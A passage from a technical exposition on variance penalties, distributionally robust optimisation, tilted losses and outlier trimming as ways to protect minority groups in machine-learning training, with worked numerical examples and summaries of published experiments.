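Maurer and Pontil therefore proposed choosing the model with the lowest value of $\hat\mu + \lambda\sqrt{V_n/n}$. This can help when one model has a loss of exactly 0.5 on every example and another has a loss of 0 or 1 at random, with a mean slightly above 0.5. If the means differ by about $1/\sqrt n$, the second model often has the lower average loss on the sample by chance, and ERM selects it. ERM's excess loss then shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, while the penalised method's shrinks as $1/n$. In a simulation with 500 candidate models, the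 penalty chose better models than ERM at every sample size from 10 to 500, although the gain was small compared with the best models' loss of about 0.25.

Maurer and Pontil expected the penalty to do worse than ERM when the better models have more variable losses, a situation they thought somewhat unnatural. It is less unnatural when there is a neglected minority. In the numerical example, the model that ERM selects has a slightly lower mean loss than the alternative (0.189 against 0.19) but twice the standard deviation (0.54 against 0.27). A penalty that rejects this model raises the average loss slightly but greatly reduces the minority's loss.

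They also left open how to minimise the objective efficiently, because it is often non-convex even when the loss is convex. For example, suppose the model predicts a single number $\theta$, the loss is $|\theta - x|$, and $x$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the losses are $1-\theta$ and $1+\theta$, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is $\theta$. For $\theta$ above 1, the mean is $\theta$ and the standard deviation is 1. If the objective adds $c$ standard deviations to the mean, with $c > 1$, its slope is $c$ up to $\theta = 1$ and then drops to 1, so the objective is not convex, because the slope of a convex function never decreases.

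### From the χ² ball to the standard deviation

Let $Q$ be a distribution in the χ² ball of radius $r$ around $P$, and write $L = dQ/dP$ for the factor by which $Q$ changes the weight of each example. Write $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $P$. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ changes the expected loss by

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mu = \mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)\,\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)(\ell-\mu)].$$

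The second equality holds because $L - 1$ averages to zero, so subtracting a constant from the loss makes no difference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average product by the product of the root mean squares:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)(\ell-\mu)] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\mu)^2]} \;\le\; \sqrt{r}\,\sigma.$$

The worst case over the ball is therefore at most $\mu + \sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$.

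Equality requires $L - 1$ to be proportional to $\ell - \mu$ and to use the whole radius, which gives

$$L = 1 + \sqrt{r}\;\frac{\ell-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

These weights average to one, but they form a distribution only if none is negative. The example with the lowest loss gets the lowest weight, so the formula is exact when $\sqrt r\,(\mu - \ell_{\min}) \le \sigma$ and too high otherwise.

The numerical example has one case of each kind. With a minority share of 0.1, the radius is 9 and the multiplier is 3:

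| | Clean version | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.19 | 0.335 |
| Standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.668 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| Exact worst case | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Formula's weight: majority, correctly labelled | 0 | −0.06 |
| Formula's weight: minority | 10 | 3.99 |
| Formula's weight: mislabelled | none present | 12.97 |

In the clean version, $0.19 + 3 \times 0.27 = 1.0$, and the condition is only just met because the majority's weight is exactly zero. This happens whenever the loss is constant within each of two groups and the smaller group has the higher loss, because the worst distribution at radius $1/\alpha - 1$ is then the smaller group alone. In the noisy version, the correctly labelled majority would need a slightly negative weight, so the formula gives too high a value. It would be exact for any radius up to 8.1.

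Staib, Wilder and Jegelka (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization*, derived the exact value when the condition fails. They studied how to select sets of items with a high expected payoff, so the signs are reversed here for losses. If the worst distribution keeps only the hardest fraction $f$ of the data, the same formula applies to the mean and variance of that fraction, with the radius reduced to $f(1+r)-1$. In the noisy version, the hardest 15 per cent is the mislabelled and minority examples. Their losses have mean 1.67 and variance 0.89, and the reduced radius is 0.5, which gives $1.67 + \sqrt{0.5\times 0.89} = 2.33$.

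The overshoot is serious when the radius is far too large. Hashimoto and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 81, at which the mean plus nine standard deviations is 2.62 in the clean version and 6.35 in the noisy version, higher than the loss of any example in the same version.

### A convex substitute

The worst case over the ball is easier to minimise than the variance penalty that approximates it, because it is convex whenever the losses are. For any fixed weights, the weighted average of convex losses is convex, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) therefore proposed minimising the worst case instead of the penalty.

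With their factor of one half, they write the radius as $\rho/n$, which makes $r = 2\rho/n$. For losses with a range of width $M$ and a sample standard deviation $s$, their theorem becomes

$$\big(\sqrt r\, s - rM\big)_+ \;\le\; \max_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \hat\mu \;\le\; \sqrt r\, s,$$

where the maximum is over the ball around the sample. The gap between the two sides is at most $rM$. For fixed $\rho$, that gap shrinks as $1/n$ while the penalty shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so the approximation improves with more data. If the population variance $\sigma^2$ is positive and $n$ is large enough, the right-hand side is exact with probability at least $1 - \exp(-n\sigma^2/11M^2)$.

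At a radius of 9, the theorem's lower bound is useless. In the clean version, $\sqrt r\, s$ is 0.81 and $rM$ is 8.1, so the bound is zero. The formula is still exact there, but we can only show this using the condition on negative weights.

### Shrinking and fixed radii

A radius of $2\rho/n$ corrects for sampling error, and it shrinks as $n$ grows because a larger sample resembles the population more closely. Duchi and Namkoong proved that, with a suitable $\rho$, the population's average loss is at most the robust objective plus a term of order $1/n$, with high probability. They also constructed a problem, estimating the median of a distribution on −1, 0 and 1, in which the robust method's excess loss shrinks as $\log n/n$ but ERM's only as $1/\sqrt n$. These guarantees concern the average loss over the population the sample was drawn from.

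A fixed radius guards against a real change in group shares, including the extreme change in which everyone belongs to the minority. The size of that change does not depend on the number of examples. If the radius $r$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$, the minority's loss is at most the mean plus $\sqrt r$ standard deviations. A shrinking radius does not give this protection. Kuhn and colleagues observe that a distributionally robust problem becomes the ordinary one as the data accumulate and the radius falls to zero.

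In the clean version with 1,000 examples and $\rho = 3$, the radius is 0.006, which covers only groups that make up at least 99.4 per cent of the population. This radius raises the minority's weight from 10 to 12 per cent, whereas a radius of 9 raises it to 100 per cent. If a competing model lowers the majority's loss from 0.1 to 0.01 but raises the minority's from 1.0 to 1.5, the objective with the small radius is 0.211 for the original model and 0.194 for the competitor, so training selects the competitor. With a radius of 9, the values are 1.0 and 1.5, so training keeps the original.

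Duchi and Namkoong's theory concerns shrinking radii, but their experiments also used large ones. In one of them, logistic regression predicted whether an HIV enzyme cuts a given protein sequence. Of 6,590 sequences, 1,360 belonged to the rare class that the enzyme does cut. The test results below are averages over 50 random splits, with nine tenths of the data for training. The second and third columns translate $\rho$ into the terms used here:

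| $\rho$ | Radius $r$ | Smallest share covered | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Mean logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 100% | 18.8% | 3.2% | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 97% | 17.0% | 3.0% | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 75% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 23% | 14.7% | 3.3% | 0.303 |

The biggest improvement came at a radius that nearly covers the rare class, whose share is 21 per cent. The average logistic loss rose by more than three quarters, but the overall error fell from 6.4 to 5.7 per cent. Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why errors on the rare class fell while the loss rose.

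They also classified 804,414 Reuters news documents into four overlapping categories. The rarest, economics, contained about 15 per cent of them. ERM found 67.6 per cent of the economics documents in the test data. With $\rho = 100{,}000$, a radius of about 2.5, the robust method found 76.8 per cent, and its precision on that category (the share of its "economics" labels that were correct) fell from 89.0 to 86.6 per cent. Raising $\rho$ to a million increased the share found to 79.7 per cent, but precision fell to 74.8 per cent.

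In both classification tasks, the small group was a class that the training labels already identified, so a developer could have given it more weight directly. The results show that a variance penalty can help a small, difficult subset without the developer specifying that subset, but they don't show that it can do the same for a minority that the labels don't distinguish from the rest of its class.

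### When a higher loss lowers the objective

A variance penalty can select a model that is worse for everyone. Suppose a developer using the clean version sets the multiplier to 5. The current model scores $0.19 + 5\times0.27 = 1.54$. A model with a loss of 1.2 on every example has no variance and scores 1.2, so training selects it, even though the majority's loss rises from 0.1 to 1.2 and the minority's from 1.0 to 1.2.

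A worst-case expected loss cannot rank the models this way, because if every example's loss rises, the expected loss rises under every distribution, and so does the maximum. The χ² ball that corresponds to a multiplier of 5 has a radius of 25, and the exact worst-case expected loss over that ball is 1.0 for the current model and 1.2 for the uniformly bad one.

The negative weights explain the failure. The formula for $L$ also gives the rate at which the penalised objective changes with each example's loss. At a multiplier of 5, a majority example has a weight of −0.67, so the objective falls when its loss rises. Increasing only the majority's loss, from 0.1 to 0.2, lowers the objective from 1.54 to 1.48, although no example's loss has fallen. The same problem occurs if the penalty uses the variance instead of the standard deviation. In this example, a slight increase in the majority's loss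 lowers the objective when the coefficient is above 5.6, and a coefficient above 14 gives the uniformly bad model the lower objective.

A developer could keep the multiplier below $\sigma/(\mu-\ell_{\min})$, but that limit changes during training. Minimising the exact worst case needs no such limit, because its weights are never negative.

### Gaps over every possible group

Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, came to the variance penalty from research on fairness. They asked how far the average loss of any group can be from the population's, where a group may be any subset of people at all. Their measure is

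$$\max_g \; w(g)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g] - \mathbb{E}[\ell]\,\big|,$$

with a weight $w(g)$ for the importance of each group.

If every group has the same weight, no method can estimate this quantity reliably from a finite sample. A few people in the population may have the highest possible loss, and they count as a group even if they are so rare that the sample probably misses them. Khani and colleagues therefore give smaller groups less weight, setting each group's weight to its share of the population raised to a power $k$ between 0 and 1. The search over all subsets then reduces to sorting the examples by loss and checking groups made up of the highest losses or of the lowest. Smaller values of $k$ give small groups more importance but require more data. Under their guarantee, halving the estimation error takes 16 times as many examples when $k = 1$ and 64 times as many when $k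 = \tfrac12$.

The case $k = \tfrac12$ leads to the variance. The total variance of the loss is the average variance within the group and the rest of the population, plus the variance between their two means. If a group has share $\alpha$ and its mean differs from the population's by $d$, the second part is $\alpha d^2/(1-\alpha)$. It cannot exceed the total, so

$$|d| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \;=\; \sqrt{\tfrac1\alpha - 1}\;\sigma.$$

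This is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound again, with the radius for a group of share $\alpha$. Khani and colleagues state it in the slightly looser form $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$. They also prove a converse for losses between 0 and 1. If the largest weighted gap is $m$, the standard deviation is at most $m\sqrt{2-4\ln m}$. So if the variance is high, some subset large enough to matter under this weighting has an average loss far from the population's.

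That subset need not be a group that anyone cares about. In the clean version of the numerical example, all the variance lies between the majority and the minority. In the noisy version, the variance between them is 0.049 out of a total of 0.446, so 89 per cent of the variance the penalty acts on is within the majority.

When group attributes are available, Khani and colleagues remove this part by averaging the losses within each group before taking the variance. They call the result coarse loss variance. (Methods based on environments penalise yet another quantity, the variance of average loss between environments.)

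They tested both penalties with logistic regression on four datasets covering local crime rates, income, credit ratings and reoffending. They computed the variance separately for each true label, because refusing a loan to someone who could repay it harms them differently from granting one to someone who cannot. The penalty that used no group attributes halved the loss variance, which lowers the bound on each group's gap by 29 per cent, and raised average loss by 2 to 3 per cent. Halving the coarse loss variance raised average loss by 1 to 2 per cent.

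On the two smallest datasets, crime and credit, the penalty without group attributes sometimes reduced differences between groups in the test data more than the coarse one did. Variances of group averages are harder to estimate from few examples, so penalising them in training may not reduce them on new data. On the same two datasets, a mild penalty lowered the average test loss as well as the variance, as expected from Maurer and Pontil's argument.

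### Exponential tilting

A related objective keeps the variance penalty's behaviour for small penalties but never assigns a negative weight. The tilted loss, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, analysed as a general alternative to ERM, is

$$R_t = \frac1t \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{t\ell}\big].$$

It approaches the mean loss as $t$ goes to zero and the highest loss as $t$ goes to infinity. Negative values of $t$ reduce the influence of outliers instead. For small $t$, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

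$$R_t = \mu + \tfrac t2\,\sigma^2 + \text{terms of order } t^2,$$

so a slight tilt amounts to a penalty on the variance. Training weights each example in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$, which is always positive, and for $t>0$ the objective is convex whenever the loss is.

The tilted loss is also a worst case in which the adversary pays for moving away from the data. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log(dQ/dP)]$. Let $Q_t$ be the distribution that reweights $P$ in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$. Substituting its density into the definition of the divergence gives, for every $Q$,

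$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \tfrac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \;=\; R_t - \tfrac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_t).$$

The last divergence is zero when $Q = Q_t$ and positive otherwise, so $R_t$ is the maximum of the left-hand side.

$R_t$ also gives a bound on the loss of an unknown minority. A group with share $\alpha$ has a density ratio of at most $1/\alpha$, so its KL divergence is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and its loss is at most $R_t + \ln(1/\alpha)/t$ for every positive $t$. Minimising this bound over $t$ gives the exact worst case over a KL ball of radius $\ln(1/\alpha)$. This is a special case of a formula that *Distributionally Robust Variance Minimization* (Birrell, 2020) proves for objectives that include a variance term. The KL ball contains the χ² ball of radius $1/\alpha - 1$, so the KL bound is never tighter than the χ² bound. Both are 1.0 in the clean version of the example. In the noisy version,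 the KL bound is 2.69, compared with 2.33 for χ² and 2.0 for CVaR.

Exponential weights are especially sensitive to mislabelled examples. In the clean version, the minority's weight rises from 10 per cent to 21 per cent at $t = 1$ and 91 per cent at $t = 5$. In the noisy version, it is 12 per cent at $t = 1$ and less than 0.01 per cent at $t = 5$, where the mislabelled examples have nearly all the weight. If the groups are known, a developer can avoid this by tilting the group averages instead of the individual losses. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes this group-level loss, which approaches the worst-group loss as $t$ grows.

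Li, Beirami and colleagues report that their training methods took no more than two to three times as long as ERM. Large values of $t$ are harder to use because the curvature of the objective can grow in proportion to $t$, which requires smaller gradient steps. Small batches are also a problem. With a single example, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so $R_t$ equals that example's loss for any value of $t$. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) accordingly finds that the standard tilted loss no longer improves fairness and robustness in online training, where examples arrive one at a time.

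## Why these objectives often return the ordinary classifier

Training with a tail loss or a variance penalty often produces a classifier that is no better for the minority than one trained with ERM, and sometimes worse, for three reasons. First, people judge classifiers by their errors, and the worst-case error over all reweightings of the data depends only on how many errors there are, not on which group they fall in. Second, a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no high losses to reweight. Third, many of the highest losses in real data come from wrong labels or unpredictable outcomes rather than from a neglected group.

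### Counting errors

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a fraction $e$ of the data. If $e$ is below $\alpha$, the hardest fraction $\alpha$ contains all the errors and some correct answers. Otherwise it consists entirely of errors. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\; e/\alpha\}.$$

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, use this formula to show that ranking classifiers by CVaR amounts to ranking them by average error. Among any set of deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input, the one with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. Three classifiers, tested on a population with a 10 per cent minority, show the consequence:

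| | Overall error | Minority error | Majority error | CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Classifier B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Classifier C | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0.6 |

CVaR does not distinguish A from B, and it ranks A above C even though A misclassifies half the minority. CVaR is still a valid upper bound on the minority's error in all three cases, but the bound is exact for A and ten times too high for B.

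Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for balls defined by any f-divergence, a family of distances that includes χ² and KL. All errors have the same loss, so the worst distribution can give them all the same weight. For the χ² ball the worst case is easy to work out. If reweighting raises the error rate from $e$ to $q$, the weight of each error changes by a factor of $q/e$ and that of each correct answer by $(1-q)/(1-e)$, which gives a divergence of $(q-e)^2/(e(1-e))$. Setting this equal to the radius $r$ gives

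$$q = e + \sqrt{r\,e\,(1-e)},$$

until $q$ reaches 1. With a radius of 9, the worst-case error is 0.70 for classifiers A and B and 0.77 for C. For every classifier with an overall error of 10 per cent or more it is 1, so the objective no longer separates good classifiers from bad ones.

This also affects the choice of settings. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who picks the regularisation strength by worst-case error rate will pick the value with the lowest ordinary error rate.

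### Steeper losses

Training rarely uses the zero-one loss, because it gives no gradient to follow. The smooth losses used instead distinguish a narrow mistake from a confident one, so the formula above does not apply to them. Hu and colleagues nevertheless proved that, under strong assumptions, DRO with a smooth loss leads to the same decisions as ERM. They assume that the model can represent any function and that the developer knows the training distribution exactly. The loss must treat the labels symmetrically and be "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimising its average gives every input its most probable label. The logistic and cross-entropy losses qualify. One solution to the DRO problem then also gives every input its most probable label under the training distribution.

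To see why, suppose that 70 per cent of the inputs of some kind have label A, but the classifier favours B. Its loss is high on that 70 per cent and low on the other 30. Swapping its scores for A and B on these inputs makes the loss high on only 30 per cent. The worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball depends only on how losses are distributed across the population and cannot rise when high losses become rarer, so the swap never makes the robust objective worse.

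In Waterbirds, the robust classifier would therefore still rely on the background whenever the bird is hard to make out. For example, a blurred bird on land might have a shape three times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. The training set has 62 landbirds on land for every waterbird on land, so the bird is still about 21 times as likely to be a landbird. ERM and χ²-DRO would both classify it as a landbird, while Group DRO could weight the two groups equally and classify it as a waterbird.

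Hu and colleagues have a weaker result for binary classification with limited data and a limited model. DRO weights each example's gradient by a factor that never decreases as the loss rises. At any stationary point of DRO training, one can fix that relation between weight and loss and build it into a new, "steeper" loss, and ordinary ERM with this loss has the same stationary point. For example, let $m$ be the classifier's score for the correct label, so that the logistic loss is $\ell = \ln(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope is $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, and multiplying this by $e^{\ell} = 1+e^{-m}$ gives $-e^{-m}$, the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. Exponential tilting with $t=1$ uses these weights, so tilting the logistic loss by that amount is the same as running ERM with the exponential loss.

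Steeper losses are usually classification-calibrated too, so ERM with such a loss still targets the best classifier on the training distribution. This requires that examples on the decision boundary keep some weight. Their logistic loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so χ²-DRO gives them weight only if its threshold $\eta$ is below 0.69. In the noisy version of the numerical example, the threshold is 0.33 at a radius of 9, so they keep some weight. CVaR at level 0.1 has a threshold of 1.0 there and gives them none, so the argument does not apply to it.

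DRO and ERM can still produce different classifiers. When a model cannot fit every group well, a steeper loss can change how errors are balanced between groups, as it did in Duchi and Namkoong's experiments with typed digits. But the argument gives no reason to expect this change to favour a particular minority, and Hu and colleagues think that the added sensitivity to outliers usually does more harm than the reweighting does good. They exempt regression, where the training loss is often also the measure of success, so lowering its worst case is a gain provided that the data contain no outliers.

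Hu and colleagues blame both the zero-one loss and the adversary's freedom to reweight examples individually. Their remedy restricts that freedom.

### Choosing a classifier at random

Zhai and colleagues, in the boosting paper, keep the unrestricted adversary but randomise the classifier. Suppose five models each have 90 per cent accuracy and no two misclassify the same example. On its own, each model has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.1. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, half the examples have an expected error of 0.2 and the rest have none. Average accuracy is still 90 per cent, but CVaR falls to 0.2. Zhai and colleagues proved that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

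The example is a weaker argument for randomness than it seems, because a majority vote of the five models would be right every time. Choosing a model at random gives each group the average of the models' error rates on that group. This can spread errors more evenly, but each group would always do at least as well with the single model that is most accurate on it.

Zhai and colleagues find suitable models by boosting, which trains a sequence of models that each concentrate on earlier models' mistakes. An example's weight grows exponentially with the number of earlier models that got it wrong. After training, a linear program chooses the probability of using each model to minimise CVaR on a validation set. The developer can change $\alpha$ later by solving the linear program again, without retraining the models.

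They tested the method on CelebA, on COMPAS (a dataset for predicting reoffending) and on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50 or 100 models for each dataset. For small values of $\alpha$, the random ensemble had a much lower CVaR of the zero-one loss than ERM on all four datasets. For large values, the linear program put nearly all the probability on the first model, which was trained by ERM, and the results matched ERM's. An ensemble of 30 models took three to six times as long to train as a single ERM model.

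These results measure performance on the hardest fraction of examples, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group loss. They also found that the ensembles improved tail performance by making more errors on the majority. Because the system picks a model at random, someone refused a credit card could also keep applying until it picked one that approved the application.

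### When the model fits every training example

A model interpolates when it fits every training example, so that all the training losses, and any reweighted average of them, are close to zero. CVaR, the χ² worst case and even the group DRO objective are then all near their minimum, however badly the model does on the minority group at test time. With only 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, a large network can memorise each one without learning to recognise new ones.

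*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, by Zhai and colleagues, shows that in some settings reweighting leads training to the same model as ERM, even though many other models also fit the training data perfectly. The results cover any method that trains on a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at every step. These methods include ERM itself, fixed group weights, group DRO, CVaR and χ²-DRO.

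The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. Each update is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta_0 \sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\!\cdot x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ and $\eta_0$ is the step size. The weights change how much of each input $x_i$ the update adds, but it always adds some combination of the inputs. The parameters can therefore only move within the space that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the data, and any method whose training error goes to zero must end there.

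Suppose the parameters start at zero and the two training inputs are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with targets 1 and −1. Training can reach only parameters of the form $a(1,0,1) + b(0,1,1)$. Fitting both targets requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$, $b=-1$ and the parameters are $(1,-1,0)$. The vector $(0,-2,1)$ also fits both examples, but training cannot reach it however the examples are weighted.

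Zhai and colleagues illustrated the theorem with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained a 784-parameter linear model three times, using ERM, fixed equal group weights and group DRO. All three training losses went to zero, and the parameters converged to the same point.

The result extends to very wide, fully connected networks. Training such a network moves its parameters so little that its output changes almost linearly with them, so the argument for linear models approximately applies. As the width $d$ grows, the difference between the reweighted network's predictions and ERM's shrinks at least as fast as $d^{-1/4}$. This version also requires a small step size and weights that converge to positive values. CVaR may give some examples zero weight, so this version may not cover it, but the linear result does whenever CVaR's training error reaches zero.

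The logistic loss needs a different argument because it never reaches zero and the parameters keep growing. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues proved that the direction of the parameters approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. That classifier does not depend on the weights either. For example, if two positive examples have inputs of length one at right angles, and the second has eight times the weight of the first, training minimises approximately $e^{-s_1} + 8e^{-s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their scores. For parameters of a given large size, the best $s_2$ exceeds $s_1$ by about $\ln 8$, or 2.1. Once both scores are in the hundreds, this difference has almost no effect on the direction of the parameters.

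These theorems assume very long training. They also assume that the network's internal features hardly change during training, which may not be true of the networks people use. Sagawa and colleagues had already found in experiments that group DRO's advantage depended on keeping the network from fitting every training example, and the theorems are best read as an explanation of that finding.

### Keeping the weights relevant

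One remedy is to regularise training by penalising the distance from the initial parameters, which makes the final model depend on the weights. But Zhai and colleagues proved that a weak penalty changes little. If a wide network trained with the squared loss still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus a term that vanishes with width. In the experiment with six digits, all three methods still converged to the same point with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, they ended at different points, and the training loss no longer went to zero. The developer therefore has to accept a worse fit to the training data to get a different model.

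Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training while some losses are still high. It helps on some easy tasks, but Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM in real applications, even with early stopping. The proof also shows that the end point of training depends on the training examples and the starting point, so more varied data or a better pretrained model can change the result when reweighting cannot.

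Changing the loss function can also make the weights matter permanently. Zhai and colleagues describe a "polynomially tailed" loss for linear classifiers, which falls as a power of the score instead of exponentially beyond some threshold. In the example with two inputs, a loss of $1/s$ means minimising $1/s_1 + 8/s_2$. For parameters of any given size, the solution makes $s_2$ twice $s_1$, so the more heavily weighted example keeps twice the margin however large the scores become. When nobody knows the groups, the developer still needs a way to give the larger weights to the minority.

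### Why a minority example can look like a mistake

The usual loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose a model relies on the background and gives any bird on land a 5 per cent chance of being a waterbird. A waterbird on land then has a loss of 3.0, and so does a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird. Training should give more weight to the first and less to the second, but their losses are identical. In Waterbirds, mislabelling only 1.6 per cent of the landbirds on land would create as many false waterbirds on land as there are real ones.

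Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested how much such examples matter on the COMPAS data, with four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. They trained small neural networks on 5,049 examples using ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO. Both robust methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Their robust losses fell steadily on both the training and test data, so a failure to minimise the objective does not explain these results.

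The researchers then trained a model by ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses. They did this five times, removing 1,000 examples in all. On the remaining 4,049, CVaR and χ²-DRO performed well and were stable. This alone does not show that the removed examples were bad data, since the same procedure would also remove correctly labelled members of a poorly served group. The researchers got better evidence by flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, which barely affected ERM but badly damaged the accuracy and stability of both robust methods.

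### Trimming the highest losses

DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data consists of outliers from an arbitrary source. For each batch, it discards the highest fraction $\epsilon$ of the losses and updates the model using the CVaR or χ² objective on the rest. In effect, it minimises the worst case over the easiest $1-\epsilon$ of the data. On the original COMPAS data, DORO made both the CVaR and χ² methods more accurate and more stable. Zhai and colleagues also report improvements in larger experiments on CelebA and CivilComments.

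Trimming works well in the running numerical example if the developer knows how much to trim. These are the values of CVaR at level 0.1 on the data that remain:

| Fraction trimmed | Clean version | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the noisy version, trimming 5 per cent removes exactly the mislabelled examples, and CVaR equals the minority's loss of 1.0. Trimming 10 per cent also removes half the minority, and the objective falls below the minority's loss, so it is no longer an upper bound on that loss. In the clean version, trimming 10 per cent removes the whole minority, so the objective depends only on the majority. Zhai and colleagues advise choosing an $\epsilon$ no lower than the true share of outliers, but the developer does not know that share, and trimming may remove minority examples if the estimate is too high.

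Even when the trimming fraction matches the true fraction of outliers, the method can discard a genuine minority instead. Suppose the task is to predict a single number under squared loss, where 90 per cent of the values are 0, a genuine minority of 5 per cent are 4, and 5 per cent are outliers at −3. The method trims 5 per cent of the data and minimises the worst-case loss over remaining groups at least as large as the minority. If it discards the outliers, the best prediction is 2, halfway between the two genuine values, and the worst-case loss is 4. If it discards the minority, the best prediction is −1.5 and the worst-case loss is only 2.25, because the outliers are closer to the majority. The method minimises over both the prediction and the data it keeps, so it predicts −1.5. The minority's loss is then 30.25, about twice the 15.6 it would have under ERM.

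*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends this approach to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. Standard losses in that field compare patients with one another, so an algorithm cannot simply sort individual losses. The paper's method alternates between shifting weight away from probable outliers and shifting it towards the hardest group in the remaining data. When the loss treats each example separately, the method includes the CVaR version of DORO as a special case. In the paper's simulations with outliers, training was stable with this method but unstable with f-divergence DRO. The developer must still choose the fraction to discard and the fraction to protect.

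### A test on tabular data

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, compared plain averaging with several levels of χ²-DRO on the same model, TabPFN-3. This pretrained network predicts the label of a row in a table from a set of labelled rows supplied with it. They kept the network fixed except for a component with 8,320 parameters (0.016 per cent of the total) that adjusts the model's attention to each labelled row. They trained this component with the χ² objective and no group labels.

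The tests covered five datasets (on income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi journeys) and six further settings that used census data from three American states. For each attribute, such as sex or race, the researchers formed four groups from the attribute and the label, took the accuracy of the worst group and averaged the results. They set the radius from an assumed share $\alpha$, using a divergence with a factor of one half. In the notation above, the radius is $r = 2(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which covers much smaller groups than $\alpha$ suggests:

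| Assumed share $\alpha$ | Radius $r$ | Smallest share covered | Worst-group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, census data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0 | 100% | 47.3% | 65.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 53% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 18% | 37.8% | 59.4% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 3% | 37.2% | 59.6% |
| 0.1 | 162 | 0.6% | 37.1% | 60.1% |

Plain averaging had the highest worst-group accuracy in both sets of tests. The robust objectives also lowered the average accuracy over groups, from 73.3 to 69.4 per cent on the five datasets at $\alpha = 0.1$. The excessive radius cannot fully explain the lower accuracy, since accuracy had already dropped sharply at a radius of 4.5.

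Outliers are a more plausible cause of these results than interpolation. Interpolation would have led all five objectives to similar classifiers, but worst-group accuracy differed by ten points. Outliers in data like these need not be recording errors. Two people with the same age, job and education can have very different incomes, and the less typical one will have a high loss under any good model. Kim and colleagues conclude only that emphasising high-loss examples may not be enough to help the worst group.

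χ²-DRO does not always lose to ERM on these tasks. With an ordinary neural network in place of TabPFN, Kim and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 47.8 per cent for χ²-DRO on the five datasets, using results from an earlier study, and 44.7 per cent for ERM. On the census data the two were almost equal, at 63.0 and 63.2 per cent.

The trainable component, though small, could help the worst groups. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters with group DRO, using groups estimated by clustering the training examples within each class, worst-group accuracy on the five datasets rose to 72.6 per cent. This objective also optimises for a worst case without true group labels, but its adversary can shift weight only between whole clusters, so it cannot single out individual examples with high losses.

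## Limiting which subsets count as groups

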